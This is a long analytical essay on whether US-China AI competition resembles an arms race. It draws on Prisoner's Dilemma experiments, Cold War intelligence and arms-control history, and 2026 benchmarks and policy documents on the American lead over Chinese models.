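Tit for two tats solves the problem. B ignores the single defection in round 3, and both players cooperate again in round 4. But a rival that understands this can defect in every other round without being punished, averaging 4 points a round while its opponent averages 1.5.

A player can be less predictable by forgiving at random. Suppose each player lets one defection in three go unpunished. After A's accident, the quarrel will last two more rounds on average. Deliberate cheating still brings no gain on average, because a player who defects once gains 2 points and then has a two-in-three chance of losing 3. If the players forgave more often, an occasional defection would raise the defector's average score. How often a player can forgive without rewarding defection depends on the payoffs.

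Between two governments, the accident might be a training run that one side considers permitted and the other considers cheating. A government that can ask about the run before retaliating has an option the programs lacked.

### Missiles, factories and names

If only the payoffs matter, what a game is called should make no difference. Rapoport and three colleagues tested this with an arms race game in *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, 1965). They gave each of 128 male students a board with twenty tokens, white on one side and blue on the other. In each play, a student decided how many tokens to turn from white to blue. Every token he turned cost him one unit and gave the other player two. If both players turned all twenty, each gained 20 units. If one turned all twenty and the other turned none, the first lost 20 and the second gained 40.

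Half of the 64 pairs played with poker chips. The other half played with tokens that showed missiles on the white side and factories on the blue side, on a board that represented a country. Each pair played 55 times, and the experimenters sorted the pairs by how they had played the last five. They classed 26 pairs as "Doves", who had turned nearly all their tokens, and 17 as "Hawks", who had turned hardly any, while 21 were in between. The pairs with missiles and factories included about as many Doves and about as many Hawks as the pairs with poker chips.

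The players' opinions made little difference either. Students with internationalist views were no more likely to end up as Doves, even when playing with missiles. One of them, an active supporter of disarmament, repeatedly rearmed at his partner's expense. He said he felt he ought to disarm but could not resist the chance of a large gain.

Speed did make a difference. In some of the plays, the students had to make their decision in twenty small steps, turning no more than two tokens at a time. They learned nothing about the other player until the end, so the slow version was strategically identical to the quick one. But pairs that began with fifteen slow plays were much more likely to become Doves than pairs that began with quick ones. Pilisuk and colleagues suspected that the slower pace gave players time to rethink the situation, though they admitted that boredom might have contributed.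 The arms-race labels may have had some influence here after all, since the tendency of quick starts to produce Hawks was strongest among the pairs with missiles.

Early replies also mattered. Pairs in which both players turned at least half their tokens in the same early play usually became Doves. Most future Hawks made a few offers at the very beginning, got nothing in return, and gave up. Pilisuk and colleagues found them cautious rather than especially treacherous. After the first few plays they hardly ever tried to cooperate, so they never found out whether it would have worked.

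A much better-known experiment seems to contradict the result about labels. In a 2004 paper, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross described having Stanford students play seven rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They told some students that it was the "Wall Street Game" and others that it was the "Community Game". About a third cooperated under the first name and about two-thirds under the second. Dormitory advisers had picked out the students they thought most likely to cooperate and those they thought most likely to defect, but the two groups behaved much alike.

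Two differences between the experiments could explain this. The names "Wall Street" and "Community" suggest how other people will behave, while Pilisuk and colleagues deliberately avoided favouring either armament or disarmament. They also measured cooperation at the end of 55 plays, when each player had plenty of evidence about his partner and no longer needed a hint from the name.

Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) tested more directly why a game's name affects cooperation. People cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game" when both players chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when one player chose first and the other saw that choice before responding. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in both versions. The researchers concluded that the name changes what players expect of each other.

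This matters for the phrase "AI race" because expectations are more important in some games than in others. In a stag hunt where a player should hold back if the other is more likely than not to do so, a name that raises the player's estimate of that chance from one-third to two-thirds changes the best choice. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cares only about the payoffs should defect whatever the game is called. Critics of the race framing therefore have the strongest case if they believe that the two countries are in a stag hunt. They also have to show that officials in Washington and Beijing base their expectations on such words. Those officials have intelligence reports and decades of dealings with each other, and in that respect they are more like Pilisuk's players after 55 plays than Stanford students in their first round.

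### Talking and answering quickly

Rapoport did not think talk alone would solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. He wrote that an agreement to cooperate only moves the dilemma to another question: "Shall I keep the agreement or break it?" If players lose nothing by making a false promise, a player who intends to cheat will make the same promise as one who doesn't.

In experiments, communication helps people cooperate. O'Grady assigned 120 people to play 150 rounds against a partner whose moves the experimenter secretly controlled. The partner cooperated with some players depending on whether they cooperated, and with others regardless of what they did. Players cooperated more with the conditional partner, and the difference grew when the partner followed the strategy more consistently. In half of the conditions, the players also exchanged notes reflecting the partner's strategy. The notes raised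 cooperation with both kinds of partner, although O'Grady had expected people to exploit the unconditional one more readily once they understood its strategy.

Daniel Balliet's 2010 review of 45 such results found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, a large effect. Face-to-face discussion had more than twice the effect of written messages. This is some evidence that meetings between delegations would build more cooperation than exchanging statements, though the people in these experiments seldom had a reason to distrust each other beforehand.

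A message may backfire where distrust already exists. O'Grady describes an experiment by Gerald Shure and colleagues in which two players had to send messages through a channel that only one of them could use at a time. The partner, again simulated, was a pacifist who always let the other player go first and never retaliated. When the pacifist explained these intentions, some players stopped dominating the channel. The explanation hardened others, who kept dominating it and thought the pacifist was trying to trick or embarrass them.

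People can also cooperate without talking if they can respond to each other fast enough. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let anonymous pairs switch between cooperation and defection at any time during a 60-second period, with earnings accumulating throughout. The median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent in most versions of the game.

To see why, suppose Axelrod's payoffs accumulate every second, and a player who has been cheated defects one second later. Compared with cooperating, the cheat gains 2 points in that first second and loses 2 in each second that follows, so defecting is worthwhile only in the last moments. If the victim needed more than 30 seconds to notice, defecting from the start would be worthwhile. The 30-second figure has no meaning outside the laboratory, but the time detection takes relative to the length of the game matters equally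 for an inspector looking for a secret AI project. Talks that speed up detection may therefore do more good than talks that only produce promises.

### From students to governments

Green's objection to Schelling's experiment, that the players had little at stake, also applies to all of these experiments. In the missile experiment, a student who achieved perfect cooperation in all 55 plays would have earned $2.20. He also dealt with only one other person, and experiments suggest that cooperation is harder with more players. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) increased the number of players while keeping the main payoffs the same, and cooperation fell. They attribute this to greater uncertainty about what the others will do. An agreement among five AI companies and two governments is likely to be more fragile than one between two students.

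Role-playing exercises resemble the decisions in question more closely. In Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures, players act as governments and companies and choose which technologies to develop. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years, and they describe races as destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these then came under strain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically.

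Exercises like this can show officials problems they had not thought of, such as a rival stealing the model they had carefully built. They are weaker evidence than the laboratory experiments about what real governments would do, because the designers decide how dangerous racing is and how much an agreement helps, and no second group plays with only the label or only the communication channel changed. If races usually end badly in the game, that may reflect the designers' beliefs about AI. Running the same exercise with and without a direct line between the American and Chinese teams would be more informative.

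Ordinary people do not always defect in laboratory Prisoner's Dilemmas, so anyone who says that the structure of the game makes an AI race inevitable needs a further argument about what makes that race different. One such argument is that this game might be played only once.

### When one move can end the game

With Axelrod's payoffs, tit for tat gives a selfish opponent good reason to cooperate only if the chance of another round is always at least two in three. People seem to respond to this chance. *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* summarises research in which people cooperated more in games with no fixed end when play was more likely to continue.

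If everyone knows which round is the last, theory predicts no cooperation at all. Nobody can be punished after the last round, so both players should defect in it. What they do in the round before then can't change what follows, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared this prediction with the behaviour of 340 people in five earlier experiments. In two-round games, hardly anyone cooperated even in the first round. In games of eight or ten rounds, first-round cooperation increased as people gained experience, while last-round cooperation was usually close to zero or soon fell to that level. Players learned to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect, and over time they defected earlier.

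People normally cooperate more in longer games because they have more to lose. Embrey and colleagues found that this explains the effect better than the difficulty of reasoning back through so many rounds. In a new experiment, they lengthened the game but kept the value of cooperating the same, and first-round cooperation hardly changed.

The unravelling of cooperation may also stop. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao and colleagues (2017) had people play twenty ten-round games a day for twenty consecutive weekdays. Cooperation in the last two rounds declined for several days and then levelled off, because some players kept cooperating even when they earned less by doing so.

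A decisive lead in AI would be worse for cooperation than a known last round, because a player could end the game by defecting. Suppose A has ten rounds left against an opponent who uses tit for tat. If A cooperates throughout, it gets 30 points. If it defects once and then cooperates again, it gets 5 points, then 0 when the opponent retaliates, then 3 in each of the remaining eight rounds. That makes 29, one point less than by cooperating. Now suppose that defecting might leave the opponent permanently unable to retaliate. If it did, A would get 5 points in all ten rounds, or 50. A should defect if it thinks the chance of this is better than 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent.

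A would have less reason to take this gamble against an opponent who never forgave. A failed attempt would leave A with 5 points plus 1 for each of nine rounds of mutual defection, 14 in all, so A would need about a 44 per cent chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. But between two unforgiving players, the first accidental defection would ruin cooperation. Forgiveness protects rivals from mistakes, but it also means that one of them loses little by trying for a decisive lead and failing.

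Rivals can reduce the danger by leaving the largest stakes until later. Andreoni and Samuelson (2005), in *Building rational cooperation*, had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma twice, with a fixed total to divide between the two rounds. It was best to "start small" and keep most of the money for the second round, so that players could find out whether their partner liked to cooperate while little money was at stake. Two governments could likewise try minor agreements on AI safety before attempting a limit on superintelligence. But the players knew that the second round would come, while a government that thinks its rival may gain a decisive lead first can't be sure there will be time for the second agreement.

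## What the historical record says about arms races and misjudgment

Unlike players in laboratory games, who know the payoffs and usually see the other player's move after each round, Cold War governments had to guess at both. Archival records and the accounts of former officials have since shown how accurate those guesses were.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that it was mass-producing such missiles. American intelligence agencies had to forecast how many it would have ready to fire. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA histories and documents, reprint the forecasts that the agencies approved in February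 1960, next to the number of launchers that later analysis established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies had very little evidence of missiles in the field, so they tried to work out what Soviet planners would want. They set out their reasoning in a secret estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would let the Soviet Union badly damage American bomber bases. They doubted that Moscow would build so many, because that would take a crash programme and still leave the country open to retaliation from submarines and from bombers already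 in the air. The Air Force disagreed about the longer term, because it thought Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would pay for it.

In both views, Moscow was following a plan that an American strategist might have drawn up. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and wait for a better model. The agencies had admitted that their calculations were "especially sensitive" to any difference between their assumptions and those of Soviet planners. Rapoport and Green had made much the same complaint about the strategists' numbers.

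Some evidence at the time cast doubt on the missile gap. In the spring of 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, thought a force of about 500 missiles would have required up to half a million construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. The Air Force replied that American intelligence must be missing the evidence. As Bird and Bird point out, the Air Force was also the service most likely to benefit from an exaggerated threat. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper, spread the blame more widely, saying that the Soviet surge in rocketry from 1957 had influenced analysts, politicians and the public.

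Better photographs settled the argument over how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In September 1961, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. They forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, while the Air Force still expected about 250. The actual number was 91. The agencies had been roughly right all along about the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, whose tests they could follow by radar.

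### Two build-ups

In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, Robert McNamara (1967), defense secretary since 1961, counted 1,000 American Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 missiles on submarines and about 600 bombers. He said that 400 one-megaton warheads would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He explained that a planner had to prepare for "a worst plausible case", but conceded that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. The missile gap can't explain the whole build-up, though, because the government kept building after it learned in September 1961 that the Soviet Union was not ahead.

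The Soviet Union then caught up. According to a declassified estimate on The Black Vault, it had 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972. A document at the National Security Archive shows that the United States had planned to stay at 1,054 land-based missiles from 1968 to 1972. This time American analysts had underestimated the Soviet buildup. The Wilson Center describes the increase as unexpected, and in 1974 Wohlstetter argued that officials had underestimated Soviet missile numbers for much of the 1960s.

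American analysts overestimated Soviet forces again in the 1970s. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some expected as many as 14,000 warheads on Soviet ICBMs by the mid-1980s. Many Americans feared that these warheads could destroy US missiles in the ground, and this fear was largely responsible for another American build-up. Soviet documents later showed that the Soviet missiles were less accurate and their silos weaker than American intelligence had believed.

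CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* records that analysts judged by the worst case. They often had a reason to, because overestimating a rival wastes money but underestimating it may lose a war. The rival can reason the same way, though. In Richardson's equations, if each country believes the other has twice as many arms as it really has, the stable race in the earlier example never levels off.

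The Soviet build-up is hard to explain by American mistakes alone. The Soviet Union kept adding launchers after the United States had stopped, and went well past the American number. But the United States was meanwhile fitting several warheads to each missile, and had about 2,200 on its ICBMs by the mid-1970s, so Moscow may still have been only reacting. The numbers are consistent with Soviet fear, ambition or a mix of both.

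### Fear or ambition

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis described two explanations for a rival's hostility. In the spiral model, the rival is frightened, and threats frighten it more. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious, and any sign of weakness encourages it.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| Why the rival arms | It fears attack | It wants to gain something |
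| Effect of a threat | It arms faster | It holds back |
| Effect of a concession | It relaxes | It asks for more |
| Usual example | Europe before 1914 | Germany in the 1930s |

A government that chooses wrongly between the spiral and deterrence models will make things worse. The spiral model resembles a stag hunt in which neither side trusts the other. In the deterrence model, the rival would exploit restraint, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

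Jervis thought that people who argued over the two models were usually disagreeing about the rival's intentions. A country's weapons alone seldom show what it intends, since frightened and ambitious governments both arm. He later suggested looking at which weapons a country buys. If it buys offensive weapons when defensive ones would protect it, it may want more than safety. This test works better for fortresses than for nuclear missiles, which a country can use to strike first or to retaliate.

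Another test is to make a small concession and see how the rival responds. The response can be hard to interpret, because a frightened government may suspect a trick and an ambitious one may pretend to be grateful. It also helps to look at when a rival takes risks. An ambitious government is likely to attack when it sees an opening, while a frightened one may attack when it feels cornered, even if the odds are bad.

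### When deterrence fails

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined this last question in ten confrontations between 1898 and 1973 that they judged to be failures of deterrence. They found that leaders had usually acted out of need rather than because they saw an opportunity. Egypt's leaders knew in 1973 that Israel was stronger and expected heavy losses. They attacked because they thought doing nothing would be politically unbearable, and hoped that outside powers would impose a ceasefire before Israel could undo their gains.

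A threat can even make such a leader more likely to attack. Suppose a government values waiting at −20 and attacking at −40, so it waits. Its rival then takes a step that lowers the value of attacking to −60 but also makes the government feel so trapped that the value of waiting falls to −70, so it attacks. Lebow and Stein thought something like this had happened in 1941, when the United States cut off Japan's oil to restrain it. Japan's leaders concluded that they had to fight soon or lose the means to fight.

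These cases show that a strategist who considers only the losses from attacking will sometimes give bad advice. They do not refute the theory, because a game theorist can include the losses from waiting in a payoff table. Lebow and Stein went further and argued that leaders under this kind of pressure stop calculating properly. In 1969, for example, Egypt's leaders had wrongly convinced themselves that Israel would not bomb targets deep inside Egypt.

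Other political scientists objected to studying only the cases where deterrence failed, because those cases alone can't show what sets failures apart from successes. Suppose deterrence fails in 10 of 100 confrontations, and all 10 involve desperate leaders. If 30 of the 90 successes also involve desperate leaders, deterrence fails against such leaders a quarter of the time and never against anyone else. If all 90 do, desperation can't explain why deterrence failed in the other 10. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett included both outcomes, collecting 54 attempts at deterrence between 1900 and 1980 and counting 31 successes.

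Lebow and Stein replied that nobody can make a reliable list of deterrence's successes, because a government that has been deterred looks just like one that never meant to attack, and the better deterrence works, the fewer traces it leaves. They also argued that most of Huth and Russett's cases were not really attempts at deterrence. The ten cases are good evidence of how deterrence can fail, but they can't show how often it does.

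### Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis was one of the ten. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration let Moscow know that it had discovered how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had, hoping this would make Khrushchev more cautious, especially over Berlin. The administration was also placing missiles in Turkey and running covert operations against Cuba. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba.

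In 1987 three well-connected Soviet officials discussed Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba with American veterans of the crisis. They said he had wanted to prevent an American invasion of Cuba, make up for Soviet weakness in long-range missiles and gain equal standing with the United States, although they disagreed about which mattered most. McNamara was surprised to learn that anyone in Moscow had feared an American first strike, but other Soviet witnesses later confirmed that such fears were common. *The Extortionist's Doctrine* (Scarry, 2024), an essay against nuclear deterrence, cites interviews with 22 Soviet military leaders which found that Soviet planners had assumed the United States would strike first.

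This supports the spiral model, since each government took steps it considered defensive that alarmed the other. But the Soviet officials were speaking 25 years later, when their government wanted better relations with Washington. A wish for equal standing could also come from ambition as easily as from fear.

The end of the Cuban missile crisis partly supports both models. Khrushchev removed the missiles when he faced a naval blockade and much stronger American forces, as a deterrence theorist would expect. But Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to take the American missiles out of Turkey. The private agreement depended on a meeting between his brother Robert and the Soviet ambassador, which supports the critics' argument that the strategists undervalued talking.

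Neither leader was fully in control. Kennedy did not know that the Soviet submarines his navy was harassing carried nuclear torpedoes. In the essay *'People, ideas, machines' II*, Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, states as fact that one commander ordered a nuclear launch and that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused his consent. The story depends heavily on the memory of one man aboard, and another Soviet submariner disputed it. Even if the story is wrong, the torpedoes were a danger that neither leader could have accounted for correctly.

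### Osgood's plan and the summer of 1963

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for getting out of an arms race spiral, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, explains its purpose and carries it out on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. It invites a similar step in return and keeps making small concessions for a while even if none comes. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side resists firmly but only as much as needed, and it keeps its ability to retaliate throughout.

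Two players who use tit for tat will keep defecting once both have started, but a player who follows Osgood can try to restore cooperation. Under Axelrod's payoffs, with ten rounds left, each player would earn 10 points if both kept defecting. If one player instead cooperates for two rounds and gives up if nothing changes, it earns 8 points against a rival that always defects. Against a rival that copies its previous move, it earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other nine, for a total of 27. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will reciprocate is better than about one in ten. A failed concession between nuclear powers could do far more harm than the loss of two points, which is why Osgood wanted the first steps to be small.

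The nearest thing to a real test began on 10 June 1963, when Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. The Soviet Union then dropped its objection to United Nations observers in Yemen, and the United States dropped an objection to the status of Hungary's delegation at the UN. On 15 June Khrushchev welcomed Kennedy's speech and said his country would stop producing strategic bombers. Five days later the two governments agreed to set up a hot line. In August they signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Scientists in the Pugwash conferences had helped to prepare the way for the treaty.

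The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called this the Kennedy experiment, noted that most of the steps required little sacrifice. The United States had completed a large series of tests the year before, and the Soviet bombers were probably being phased out. Other factors could also explain the thaw. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both leaders, their governments had been discussing a test ban for years, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. With only one case, we can't tell how much Osgood's method contributed.

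Time's *Defense* reported that McNamara told senators the treaty's most serious risk might be "euphoria", which could make Americans careless about their defences. Americans did not become careless, and the United States completed its planned missile force. The Soviet Union increased its ICBM launchers from 91 to 1,527 in about nine years. The exchanges of 1963 made the two governments less hostile for a time but did not stop the arms race.

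### The peace and the broken promise

The strategists can point out that the war they were trying to prevent never happened. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) quotes the biochemist Paul Doty, who in 1967 called mutual deterrence an "unpleasant code by which to live" but said that it had worked. Some critics had predicted much worse, including the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow, who warned in 1960 that if the arms race continued, some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most.

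Both superpowers had nuclear weapons for 42 years, from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. If the risk of nuclear war had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 1 per cent. At 2 per cent a year it would have been 43 per cent, and at 1 per cent a year, 66 per cent. So Snow was almost certainly too gloomy. But we can't tell from the absence of nuclear war whether deterrence was safe or carried a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war every year.

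Interviews with former Soviet officers, from a study described by the History News Network, give the strategists some further support. The interviews showed that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness, and confirmed that Moscow had wanted superiority and had wanted to avoid nuclear war. Deterrence theory describes governments with both of these aims. The peace also depended on restraint in Washington. Zagare notes that some Americans pushed for a pre-emptive attack on the Soviet Union during the Eisenhower years, and that Eisenhower disagreed.

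The history of biological weapons fits the critics' case less well. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme without waiting for Moscow to do the same, a larger step of the kind Osgood had recommended. In 1972 both countries signed a convention that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat, until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after one of its scientists defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

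Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who defected that year, said he had believed the United States was cheating too. If many of his colleagues thought the same, fear may explain even the Soviet cheating. But Rapoport had advised people to credit an opponent with their own virtues, and an American who followed that advice in 1972 would have been badly wrong. An inspection system might have exposed the Soviet programme and corrected any belief in Moscow that the United States was cheating.

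The 1963 test ban also had no inspections, but it covered only tests that each country could detect from outside the other's territory. The two governments left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. The critics were right that adversaries could negotiate agreements, as both this treaty and the biological weapons ban show, but negotiating the biological weapons ban was not enough to make it work.

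### Watching a rival's AI

Satellites can already photograph large data centres, which makes AI easier to watch in one respect than Soviet missiles were in 1960. But photographs do not show how good a company's methods are or how efficiently it uses its chips. American estimates of China's progress could therefore be too high, like the missile forecasts of 1960, or too low, like those of the mid-1960s, and Chinese estimates of American progress could be wrong in the same ways. A surprising new model from the other country may, like Sputnik, make people assume that country is further ahead than the model proves. An AI company that wants government contracts or lighter regulation also has an interest in estimates that make a foreign rival look strong, much as the Air Force did.

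A limit on very large data centres would resemble the test ban, since each government could check much of the other's compliance from outside the country. A promise not to pursue a certain kind of research would be closer to the biological weapons ban, since a government could break it in an ordinary-looking laboratory and its rival might not find out for years.

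## What the United States and China are competing over

The White House describes AI as a race for global dominance, which only one country can have. If this is right, whatever China gains from AI is a loss for the United States, and the objection to zero-sum thinking fails. Checking the White House's description requires looking at what each country has and wants, and whether the other could have it too.

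### The gap in months

People usually measure the contest by how long Chinese companies take to match the best American model. According to the research group Epoch AI, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The lag has ranged from four to fourteen months.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models swung widely during 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 model in April and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in one kind of programming test. Kimi K3 ranked third on an index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis but had fallen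 to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026).

By 8 December no Chinese model was in the index's top ten. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). In January the gap had been 4 points. Part of the increase came from a change to the index, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long jobs that a model carries out as an agent. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as new releases raised the best American score by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

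CAISI uses a method from school testing that treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), then finds the abilities that best fit the results. On its scale, where every 200 points roughly triple the odds of success, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. If V4 solves an easier task 95 per cent of the time, the difference is less than 5 percentage points. So the gap of around 3 per cent that China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called the lowest on record does not necessarily contradict a lag of many months.

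The choice of tasks also matters. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI added unpublished tasks, which a company can't train its model to pass. On a private programming test, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The gap was smaller on a well-known set of science questions, where they scored 90 and 96. CAISI is part of the US government, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and its figure is probably more reliable.

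The analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that converting scores into months adds another uncertainty, because companies release models at irregular intervals and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one. Suppose American models score 40 in January and 50 in May, and a Chinese model scores 45 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind counting from the January model, four counting from the May model, and six if one assumes American scores rose steadily in between.

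Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at skill in cyberattacks. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for similar models in 2025. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a lag of up to nine months. The American lead is therefore real, but nobody can say how long it is to within a few months, and some supporters of a race think a lead of a few months would be decisive.

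### Chips, money and users

The American lead is much larger in computing power. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 per cent. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026). Private investment is a poor measure of Chinese spending, though. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing support leading Chinese developers.

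China is stronger in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Chinese models accounted for about 41 per cent of a year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, according to 虎嗅网's *别再问追没追上* (2026). American companies use them too. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* recounts that the programming company Cursor built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

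Low prices helped spread Chinese models, but by December some American models had become cheaper for the same work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average cost of $1.01 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, thinks China's real advantage is in using AI. He says ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users and China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots. These figures are better evidence of scale than of benefit, since many factory robots use little AI. Huxiu's June comparison, which relied mainly on user reports, also found that Chinese models were less dependable in long programming jobs and in large companies.

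The newest model may matter less to armed forces than the newest one they have approved. Graylin writes that the United States can take more than a year to approve a model for secret work, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. He thinks Chinese agencies face fewer delays. If so, China could give its officers a better model than American officers have, even if its laboratories were seven months behind. In a long war, however, both sides would probably approve models faster, and the laboratory lead would matter more.

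### Do they want the same thing?

Kahl argues that the two countries are competing in several fields, including models, chips, technical standards and robots, and that an advantage in one does not automatically carry over to the others. He expects each country to lead in some fields. In 2025 Selina Xu, a technology researcher, and Eric Schmidt argued that Silicon Valley was too absorbed in superhuman AI while China concentrated on using the AI it already had. Graylin goes further, saying the competitors are "headed to different destinations".

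Chinese policy documents mostly support this. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI development that was self-reliant and focused on applications. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers industry, consumption, public services and government. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. But the plan also calls for stronger basic models, and a 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

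Chinese companies sound much more like American ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company was aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a stage on the way to superintelligence. Executives have reason to say such things to attract investors and recruits, but their companies also keep training larger models. An analyst who reads only government plans will therefore underestimate China's interest in building the most advanced AI.

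These companies do not act as a single group either. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders. Graylin says the Chinese companies compete with one another mainly to survive, and that each chose open weights for its own commercial reasons. The House committees call open release a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent, and note that the State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". Both could be true, since the government can support a practice that the companies began for their own reasons. Graylin accepts that Beijing can direct the companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake.

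China's treatment of American chips is better evidence of its aims than its speeches are. After the United States agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip, the Chinese government made companies seek approval to buy it. Graylin, citing remarks by the American commerce secretary, reports that China had not bought any. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would have been very unlikely to obstruct its own laboratories. China may have been planning for a longer contest, in which it did not want to depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

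Other evidence suggests that the two countries' goals overlap. China's 2019 defence white paper said that war was moving towards "intelligentized" forms, in which AI plays a central part. The Washington think tank CNAS judged in its report *Red Lines*, which 虎嗅网 (2026) carried in Chinese, that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had so far kept the military from using them widely. An army can also adapt models built for factories, so even a purely economic programme would worry a rival.

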